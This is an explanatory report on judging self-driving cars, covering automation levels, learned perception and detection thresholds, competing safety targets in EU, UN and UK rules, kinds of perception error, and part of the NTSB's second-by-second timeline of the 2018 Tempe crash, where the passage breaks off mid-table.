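# Self-driving cars and learned perception: how to judge when an automated driver should be trusted with control

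## What an automated driver does and what handing over control means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computer can steer, brake and accelerate through traffic while nobody inside drives. Google began its project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. By late 2026 several thousand such cars carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, and far more private cars have software that steers and brakes while a person stays responsible. Both kinds depend on learned perception, which is software that turns sensor data into a description of the road and what is on it. This software usually consists of neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's rules. Such networks handle ordinary scenes well but occasionally fail in ways nobody foresaw, which makes it hard to decide whether to let one take over from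 a human driver.

### The driving task and where it applies

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for what a driver does in real time. Some of this happens within milliseconds, such as steering to stay in a lane or braking for a sudden hazard, and some takes seconds, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap or overtaking. The task also includes watching the road, signalling and sounding the horn. It excludes choosing the destination and waypoints, so a passenger who tells a car where to go is not driving it.

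An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform this whole task within stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Those conditions, called its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic for which the developer designed it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the field's terms, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A real domain can be narrower. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, describes a system that American drivers could use only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph.

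The domain in which an automated driver is allowed to operate can also shrink. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued to drive on city streets, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Whether a car is safe enough therefore depends on the roads and conditions in which it will drive.

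### Three ways to share the driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. From Level 3 up, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. Level 5 would do so without limits on where or in what conditions it could drive. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

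Three arrangements matter for a decision about handing over control.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | Who acts when something fails | Who is in charge of the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised automation (Level 2) | The person, all the time | The person, at once | The person, throughout |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system | The person, after a takeover request; the system may cover some failures | The system, until the person takes over |
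| Driverless operation (Level 4) | The system | The system | The system; nobody in the car has to drive |

People most often overlook the middle column. Under supervised automation, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The car need not detect its own mistakes, because that is the driver's job. Under conditional automation, the person may look away but must resume driving when the car signals a takeover request.

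A car that can drive itself may still need a person's help when a component fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain. SAE International (2016) treated coping with these situations as a separate ability from performing the driving task. A Level 3 system can perform the driving task but may lack part of the ability to cope. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision made clear that some automated fallback is possible at Level 3. A Level 4 system must manage entirely without the people inside, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Staff elsewhere may offer advice or permission, known as remote assistance, while the car keeps driving itself.

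These roles describe what the design requires of people, which may differ from what they do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A system can therefore count as supervised even when nobody is watching the road.

The levels of driving automation do not determine who pays after a crash. *Automated Driving*, an older summary of the standard, describes them as technical rather than legal. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) nonetheless treats the manufacturer as liable from Level 3 upwards. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang, a Chinese official, says responsibility at Level 3 can be divided among the driver, the carmaker and the system supplier. Liu's version is the safer one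 to assume, because knowing a car's level is no substitute for reading the local law.

The European Commission's 2022 text allows vehicles with both a manual and a fully automated mode to switch between the two only at a standstill. With conditional automation, by contrast, the person may have to take over at motorway speed.

### One pass from the sensors to a path

Many times a second, the software uses raw sensor data to decide where the car should be in the next few seconds. A conventional design splits this work into perception (what is around the car now), prediction (what those things will do) and planning (what the car should do in response).

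The sensors have different strengths. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, provides precise three-dimensional shape. Cameras capture details that shape doesn't reveal, such as the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo also uses a detailed stored map.

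Perception then turns these streams into a list of objects. *A Unified Perception-Language-Action Framework for Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one way to do this. A neural network finds objects in the lidar point cloud and fits a three-dimensional box around each. A separate routine groups neighbouring radar points into objects. A further step reconciles the two sets so that positions and speeds agree in time and space. Each entry in the list has a type, a length, width and height in metres, a position relative to the car, and a velocity in three directions. In one sample entry, the object moves at 1.26 metres per second, about walking pace, along one axis and barely moves along the other two. Detection networks normally also give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1.

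When a cyclist is 20 metres ahead, close to a parked van, perception lists the cyclist with a box, a speed and a score of, say, 0.9. Prediction then assigns probabilities to what the cyclist might do next, with swinging out around the van more likely than braking behind it. The planner generates several candidate paths, discards those that come too near any likely position of the cyclist, and picks one that slows the car and leaves room. If perception misses the cyclist, the error carries through to the later stages. Prediction has no cyclist to project forward, and the planner, though working correctly, may choose a path straight along the kerb.

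The system in Waymo's cars follows this outline with fewer, larger networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect objects, and a second, slower one that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, which the car should avoid by taking another route even if the lane beside it is free. A decoder combines both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer then checks each path before the car follows it. Such a check can reject a path that runs through a detected object, but it can catch a path through an undetected one only if it uses evidence other than the list of detected objects.

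### How a network learns, and what a threshold does

A detection network starts with arbitrary settings. Engineers show it an image or lidar scan in which someone has already drawn a box around each object and given it a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". The network produces its own boxes and labels, a formula measures how far they are from the correct ones, and a procedure adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the difference. Engineers repeat this over millions of examples. People once made most of these labels by hand, but developers now automate much of the work. Waymo, for example, uses "auto-labelers" to categorise its driving data. The trained network fits the examples, but nobody has written down a rule for what a pedestrian is that engineers could inspect for gaps.

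Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run on a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour for use in the car. A test result for the teacher therefore may not apply to the car.

In use, the network proposes many candidate objects, most of them with low scores. The software passes on only the candidates that score at or above a cut-off called the confidence threshold. Suppose that on one street the network proposes seven pedestrians. Four are real and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, the last half hidden by a van. The other three are a shop-window dummy at 0.60, a poster at 0.40 and a shadow at 0.10.

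- With a threshold of 0.50, the software reports three of the people and the dummy. That is one missed detection and one false detection.
- At 0.30 it also reports the half-hidden person, and the poster with them: nothing missed, two false.
- At 0.65 both false detections are gone and the half-hidden person is missing again.

No threshold gets all seven right, because the half-hidden person scores below both the dummy and the poster. A missed detection is a real object that scores below the threshold, and a false detection is a wrong candidate that scores at or above it. In general, as the threshold rises, the number of missed detections stays the same or grows, while the number of false detections stays the same or falls. Moving the threshold therefore only trades one error for the other, but a better network or an additional sensor can separate the scores of real objects from those of wrong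 candidates.

Missing a pedestrian may lead to a collision, and detecting one who is not there may lead to hard braking in front of a lorry. The developer sets the detection threshold, and so chooses how many false detections to accept in order to miss fewer pedestrians. A low rate of missed detections therefore means little unless the rate of false detections at the same threshold is reported with it, and both rates should come from the software version that will be on the road.

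The European Commission lists false and missed detections among the hazards that arise without any system fault. A car can fail to detect a person even when every component works as its designers intended.

### Systems without an object list

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a path, or directly into steering and braking, without first producing a list of objects. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites CIL, a method in which one network takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs the driving action. Developers train such networks mostly by imitation, where the label is what a human driver did in the same situation, or by reinforcement learning, where the network tries actions and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

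This design addresses a weakness in the conventional one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Training everything together around the final path avoids these problems. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), end-to-end networks trained on data from large fleets have begun to outperform modular systems on measures of performance and passenger comfort. However, good average driving is weak evidence about rare errors.

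Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the dispute remains open. The two camps are also closer than the dispute suggests. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo also trains the model in its commercial cars end to end. The difference is that Waymo's model also produces explicit representations of objects, which other software can check.

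Someone judging a system therefore learns more from whether it produces a list of objects, and whether its path depends on that list, than from the label "end-to-end". If both are true, an examiner can compare the list with the actual street and count the missing objects. Without a list, the examiner can test only the driving, and cannot tell from a near miss with a pedestrian whether the network failed to detect the person or detected the person and planned badly. Some end-to-end networks learn object detection as a side task, which helps with diagnosis, but a correct detection does not prove that the path took the object into account.

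### What is on the road in late 2026

Supervised automation is by far the most common of the three arrangements. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had 1.74 million paid users at the end of September 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), and more than three quarters of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America had it. It was available in nine EU countries. Because the name has caused trouble, Tesla agreed to call the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, as The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) reports. Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Ford also sell supervised systems.

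Conditional (Level 3) automation is rare, and it is becoming rarer in Europe and the United States. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and expects Mercedes to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked only in narrow conditions and often switched themselves off. China, by contrast, is slowly introducing the technology. On 15 December 2025, its industry ministry approved two Level 3 sedans for public roads, one for up to 80 km/h in Beijing and one for up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* adds that drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long or leave the seat.

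Driverless operation has grown quickly. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, and Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas where it operates. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The company has driven more than 200 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle.

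Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, including distance with a safety operator on board. According to Baidu, the service had driven over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) fully driverless as of August.

Tesla's unsupervised operation is much smaller, with nearly two million miles by the end of September. Tesla had more vehicles than Waymo on the Texas register of automated vehicles in mid-November (1,507 against 1,321), but a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Some of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over even in an emergency. The Tesla brand alone does not show whether a robotaxi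 is supervised, because those in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety monitor under California's rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

### What a judge has to find out

Whoever decides whether a particular system may drive on particular roads first needs to set a target for how safe it must be, and compared with which drivers. They then need to know what kinds of mistake its perception makes, and how often it made them on recorded data and on the test track. Those tests will probably be too small to catch the rarest errors, so they also need to know how many miles of driving it would take to measure how often such errors occur, and whether simulation or mathematical proof can find them sooner. Finally, they need to know whether the system detects when its sensors or network no longer give a usable picture of the road.

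If the design relies on a person, that person needs testing too. The tests should establish whether an ordinary driver can supervise a car that almost never errs, whether someone who has been reading can take back control in the seconds available, and what the car does if nobody responds. An approval authority then has to decide whether the developer's evidence forms an argument for approval rather than just a large set of results. Once the cars are in service, their crash record can be compared with that of human drivers, and somebody must decide what should trigger a restriction and how fast. Only then can anyone judge whether the evidence supports this arrangement in this domain with this version of the software.

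## Deciding how safe is safe enough

No car is free of risk, and an automated car that stopped at every slight doubt would be useless as transport. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) distinguish an absolute notion of safety, which allows no risk, from a relative one, which allows risk below some limit. Engineers and European rules use the relative notion, while everyday speech tends towards the absolute one. A relative target must specify the limit. Most proposals set it by comparison with human drivers, but they disagree about which drivers to use and how much safer the car must be.

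### Safer than human drivers on average

The most familiar target is a lower rate of harm than human drivers cause, which engineers call a positive risk balance. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made it a condition for licensing such cars. Developers typically express the target in deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which the safety engineer Philip Koopman co-wrote, recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage. It also advises against using a national death rate as the benchmark, because the car will drive only in its operational design domain.

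Self-driving cars can meet this per-mile target and still add to total harm. If cheap robotaxis draw passengers away from trains, which are far safer than cars, more people may die even though each robotaxi is safer than a human-driven taxi.

### No unreasonable risk

EU law requires the absence of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines such risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, did not change that definition.

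How safe an automated vehicle must be depends largely on what it is compared with. The Commission's non-binding guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), pairs a robotaxi with a taxi, an automated shuttle with a bus, and a hub-to-hub goods vehicle with a truck. The manufacturer chooses the comparison and defines its own acceptance criteria, which it must justify to the approval authority.

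The same phrase sets a different standard elsewhere. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers conditional automation, compares the car with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", as Nolte and colleagues report. The EU definition for driverless vehicles does not mention competence or care, although manufacturers must consider any existing data on careful drivers. A developer's statement that its car is free of unreasonable risk therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the developer is using.

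### As good as a competent and careful driver

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among their supporters. The central principle of the January draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words, but adds that road safety in Great Britain must be better with the vehicles than without them, which takes in the risk added when people ride in a robotaxi instead of a train.

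This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because police record crashes but nobody records the miles that careful people drive. The UN draft set no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

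In May the British government proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) allows two approaches. One is to test whether a reference driver, a model with a stated reaction time and braking ability, would have avoided a given crash. Waymo has built such a model, which a later section covers. The other is to examine behaviour, such as the distance a good driver keeps from a cyclist.

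*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to quantify competent driving. Expert assessors judge a human driver during driving sessions, and researchers use their opinions to find the acceptable ranges of driving behaviour. Europe would need many more of these sessions, because the ranges vary with the situation and each country's driving culture.

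Where regulators have written numbers down, the result can be stricter than any human could meet. The European Commission's 2022 rules say when a driverless car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it. They use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a car with belted passengers, the thresholds in the rules fit this formula:

minimum time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2

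Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the braking in metres per second squared, 0.1 is the delay in seconds before braking starts, and 0.3 is the number of seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in with more time than that, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the car must not hit it. Elsewhere the same rules allow other drivers 1.5 seconds to react. With that delay in place of 0.1, the threshold would be 3.04 seconds, or about 51 metres, so a car that reacted only as fast as such a driver would fail the requirement.

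### Several times safer

Members of the public often want more safety than any of these rules require. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who were told that an automated car was exactly as safe as a human driver mostly did not consider that safe enough.

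A 2019 study by Nees found that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car described as "safer than the average driver" may still sound to them like a worse driver than they are. Pedestrians and cyclists, who bear much of the harm from other people's driving, viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Survey answers are a weak basis for a legal threshold because they measure attitudes to a technology that most respondents have never used. They still matter to a developer that needs public consent. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that a manufacturer may take into account society's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and they suggest tightening the criteria over time.

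### The case for releasing early

If automated cars must be much safer than human drivers before release, people will go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers work towards that standard. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures for the United States and compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and in many it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

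A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. Suppose automated cars do a tenth of the driving, and that human drivers would cause 3,664 deaths a year over those miles. Cars that are 10 percent safer would prevent about 366 of these deaths a year, or 3,664 over ten years. Cars that are 90 percent safer would prevent about 3,300 a year. If the 90 percent safer cars will arrive in ten years whether or not the 10 percent safer cars are released now, early release is a clear gain. If experience on the road brings them a year sooner, early release saves about 2,900 more lives.

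The same difference can count against early release. If a bad crash turns the public or regulators against the technology and delays the better cars by 15 months, the loss cancels the whole ten years' gain. The case for early release therefore depends less on the first 10 percent improvement in safety than on the belief that early cars speed up the arrival of better ones. It also assumes that someone can tell before release that a car is 10 percent safer and not 10 percent more dangerous, which is very hard because deaths per mile are so rare.

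### What an average can hide

Koopman accepts that automated cars should cause less harm overall but argues that this is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen list complications that a comparison of overall harm leaves out, including negligence, fairness and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

Suppose that over 10 billion miles human drivers would kill 110 people, 88 in vehicles and 22 on foot. Over the same distance, automated cars would kill 77 people, 44 in vehicles and 33 on foot. Total deaths would fall by 30 percent, so the cars would have a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Most of the benefit would go to passengers, who chose to get into the car, while the added risk would fall on pedestrians, who made no such choice. If most of the additional victims were children,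 whom a network might detect less reliably than adults, few people would accept the lower total as a defence.

Koopman holds that a good average safety record should not excuse a computer driver's negligence, just as thirty years of careful driving does not excuse a person who runs a red light and kills someone. California's recent freeway ban on Waymo fits this view, since the state was responding to a specific kind of bad driving, repeated entry into construction zones.

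A defender of early release can answer that almost any safety measure shifts some risk, and that giving every group a veto would block changes that save many lives. Also, nobody could check death rates for each group before release. Waymo has driven just over 200 million rider-only miles, and the 33 pedestrian deaths in the example would take fifty times as many.

These replies count against a strict rule that no group's death rate may rise, but they don't justify using the average death rate as the only test. Examiners can test for particular failures long before deaths accumulate, by checking whether the car detects children as reliably as adults and whether it stops at red lights. The European Commission's rules already include some specific requirements of this kind. They forbid a car to put the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers, and require it, at up to 60 km/h,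 to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. A car must meet both requirements however low its average death rate is. If a car fails such a test only in some places, the developer can keep it out of those places and release it elsewhere, which preserves part of the gain that Kalra and Groves wanted.

### From a rate per hour to a rate per mile

A footnote in the European Commission's 2022 text gives the one overall number in the EU rules, an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about 0.33 per 100 million.

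With human drivers, the United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, or one per 91 million, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but a full year is the safer basis because crash rates vary with the season. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, publishes a separate series with higher figures, so a comparison should not mix the two.

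At 30 mph, the EU figure is 3.3 times stricter than the US average. At 60 mph, the same hourly rate comes to 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 6.6 times stricter than the US average. It would equal the US average only at about 9 mph. Because the comparison depends on speed, a developer that quotes an hourly figure should also state the average speed.

The Commission derived its figure from EU crashes involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, on roads that differ from American ones, so the ratio does not mean that the EU demands a car three times safer than a European driver. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that a manufacturer may use another measure. They also stress that totals of this kind do not separate careful drivers from the rest or show what newer safety technology achieves, and they suggest a more ambitious threshold to make up for such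 gaps.

### Changing the drivers in the comparison

The American figure of 1.10 covers every driver, every age of car and every type of road. A narrower comparison can change the target substantially. In recent years, roughly three in ten US road deaths have involved a drunk driver. The table combines that share with an assumption that drunk drivers account for 1 percent of miles. The reductions for newer cars and for the chosen city streets are invented to show the arithmetic.

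| Human drivers in the comparison | Assumption | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US drivers, 2025 | None | 1.10 | 91 million |
| Sober drivers | 30% fewer deaths, 1% fewer miles | 0.78 | 129 million |
| Drivers of newer cars | Rate 20% lower | 0.88 | 114 million |
| Drivers on the same city streets | Rate 40% lower | 0.66 | 152 million |
| Sober drivers of newer cars on those streets | All three combined | 0.37 | 268 million |

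An automated car with 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles is twice as safe as the average American driver, but about 50 percent more dangerous than a sober person driving a newer car on the same streets. The combined row is rough because the three effects overlap. For example, drunk drivers may be more common in older cars. Comparing the car with human drivers on the same roads can also set an easier target than the national average, as it would on fast rural roads, where human drivers have more deadly crashes per mile.

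Comparing the car with human drivers on the same kinds of roads is the least controversial of these adjustments, since a car that never leaves the city should get no credit for avoiding rural crashes. Whether to leave out drunk drivers depends on the decision being made. An estimate of how many lives a robotaxi service will save should include them, because some passengers would otherwise have driven drunk or ridden with someone who had been drinking. But a person who drove as badly as a drunk driver would not be given a license, so the comparison should exclude drunk drivers when the question is whether the car drives acceptably.

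The right comparison also depends on the level of automation. For supervised automation, it should be between a person using the system and a similar person driving a similar car without it. If the system alone would crash ten times as often as the person driving without it, the supervisor must prevent more than 90 percent of those crashes for the combination to be safer. For conditional automation, crashes just after a takeover request should count against the system even though a person was steering, because the handover is part of the design. The car's own driving record can be compared directly with that of human drivers only in driverless operation.

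## How learned perception makes mistakes

An automated car may hit someone or break a traffic rule because perception gave its planner a wrong description of the road. Different errors in the description have different causes and lead to different kinds of bad driving.

### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | Likely effect on the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A pedestrian in dark clothing is absent from the object list | The car does not slow down |
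| False detection | A cloud of steam appears on the list as a solid object | The car brakes hard for nothing |
| Wrong class | A cyclist appears as a pedestrian | Prediction expects walking pace |
| Wrong position, size or speed | A parked lorry appears half a metre too far from the lane | The car passes too close |
| Lost track | The car ahead vanishes from the list and returns as a new object | Prediction has no record of its movement |
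| Missed meaning | Cones appear as cones, but not as a closed lane | The car drives into the roadworks |

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two more kinds of perception error. A blind region is a whole area that the sensors don't cover, for example because of where they are mounted. Latency is a delay, often from an overloaded processor, that makes a correct description of the scene arrive too late. At 45 mph, a car travels two metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

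Needless braking, often called phantom braking, mainly endangers people travelling behind the car. How much a false detection matters depends on where it appears. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates boxes that are the wrong size or slightly misplaced from "ghost" detections, which have no real pedestrian near them. It argues that an extra box in a crowd disrupts driving less than a random one elsewhere. The car probably has to slow down for the crowd anyway.

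Many errors have little effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated the effect of each error. For a false detection, they added up the speed lost by slowing for an object that was not there. For a missed detection, they calculated the hardest braking needed to avoid the object. On two public datasets of recorded driving, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. That share depends on the thresholds chosen, and they offer the method for finding errors worth studying, not for proving a car safe.

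The later a car detects a pedestrian, the harder it must brake. To stop from speed v within distance d, it must decelerate at v² / (2d). At 15 metres per second (34 mph), a pedestrian detected 40 metres away requires 2.8 metres per second squared, a firm but ordinary stop. If the car first detects the pedestrian at 15 metres, it needs 7.5 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking.

Predicting where an object will go also requires information about how it has been moving. A program called a tracker links successive detections of the same object and calculates its speed and direction. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Misses tend to come in runs, because glare that hides a car at one moment is usually still there a tenth of a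 second later. A detector with a good average score can therefore still miss one object for long enough that the self-driving car hits it. If misses were independent and the detector missed the stopped car one time in ten, fourteen misses in a row would occur about once in 100 trillion sequences.

*SoK* (2025), a review of deliberate attacks on car sensors, found that the later stages of tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error. A mistake about the car's own location also spreads, because the software uses that location to work out where everything else is.

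### Why the errors happen

Training reduces a network's average error over all its examples, so it does little to correct faults that affect very few of them. Suppose one labelled pedestrian in 100,000 uses a wheelchair. A network that misses every wheelchair user but detects everyone else still detects 99.999% of pedestrians. Engineers can add more examples of wheelchair users, but only if they think of it, and there are countless other rare cases. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that rare events occur too seldom for a network to learn them by ordinary imitation and vary too much for a fixed set of test scenarios to cover.

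Even common objects can become hard for a network to recognise when driving conditions differ from those in its training data. This difference is called distribution shift. A network trained mainly on dry, sunny streets may rely on sharp outlines that disappear at night or in fog. A new city brings different road markings, vehicles and clothing. The network's confidence score does not always fall in unfamiliar conditions, so it can be high even when the network is wrong.

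A car's own mistakes can put it in unfamiliar situations. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a driving network that learned mostly from expert demonstrations. In tests where the car's actions affected what happened next, it sometimes changed lanes too early or too aggressively and then failed to recover safely. Expert drivers rarely get into such positions, so the training data probably contained few examples of how to get out of them.

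Occlusion, where one object hides another, can cause two errors. The system may miss a half-hidden pedestrian because its confidence score for the detection falls below the threshold. If a van hides the pedestrian completely, the cameras and lidar have nothing to detect, and the system may wrongly treat the hidden space as empty. An automated driver has to slow down there, as a careful human driver does, because someone might step out.

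Each sensor also has physical limits that training cannot remove:

- Cameras lose detail in darkness and glare, or when dirt covers the lens, and a single image does not measure distance directly.
- Lidar returns fewer points from distant objects. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, a person half a metre wide catches about seven beams in each row at 20 metres, but only one or two at 100 metres. Fog and spray scatter the pulses, and some dark surfaces reflect little light.
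- Radar gives only a coarse outline, so a stopped car can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or a roadside sign.

People can exploit these weaknesses. Markings on a sign or road that a human driver would ignore can change a network's output, and false signals can mislead a sensor. Altered signs can cause errors because the network learned which visual features went with each label in its training examples, and these may not be the features people use.

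### Seeing the object but missing its meaning

Cones set in a row across a lane mean that the lane is closed, but the same cones stacked on a lorry do not. A person standing in the road with one arm raised may be hailing a taxi or directing traffic. A list of objects' types, sizes and speeds does not capture such differences unless engineers add them. These differences are common in construction zones, where Waymo's cars made the errors that led to California's freeway ban.

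To interpret unusual scenes, developers have turned to vision-language models, which are networks that process images and text together. Waymo uses one as a slower component of its system, where it helps cars interpret a police officer's hand signals. The company says these models judge space too poorly to be used on their own. According to Understanding AI, they can also overlook objects or report ones that aren't there.

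*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) investigated where small models of this kind go wrong. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They showed the images to five models small enough for a car's computer, one of them in two versions. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the images apart using only the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeded, the information was inside the model in a readily usable form.

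The probes easily detected whether an object was present, but often not which way it faced. Presence also became harder to detect as the object moved further away. In some cases the probe succeeded but the model still answered wrongly, which Theodoridis and colleagues call a "cognitive failure". They use "perceptual failure" for cases where the probe finds no usable information. A better camera or image network might fix a perceptual failure, but fixing a cognitive failure requires changing how the model uses the information it already has. The models answered questions about simulated images and did not drive, so the results show possible weaknesses but not how often a car would fail.

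### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had added its own driving software, lidar, radar and cameras to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software did all the driving, while an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

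The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
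| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, from radar | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, from lidar | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
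| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
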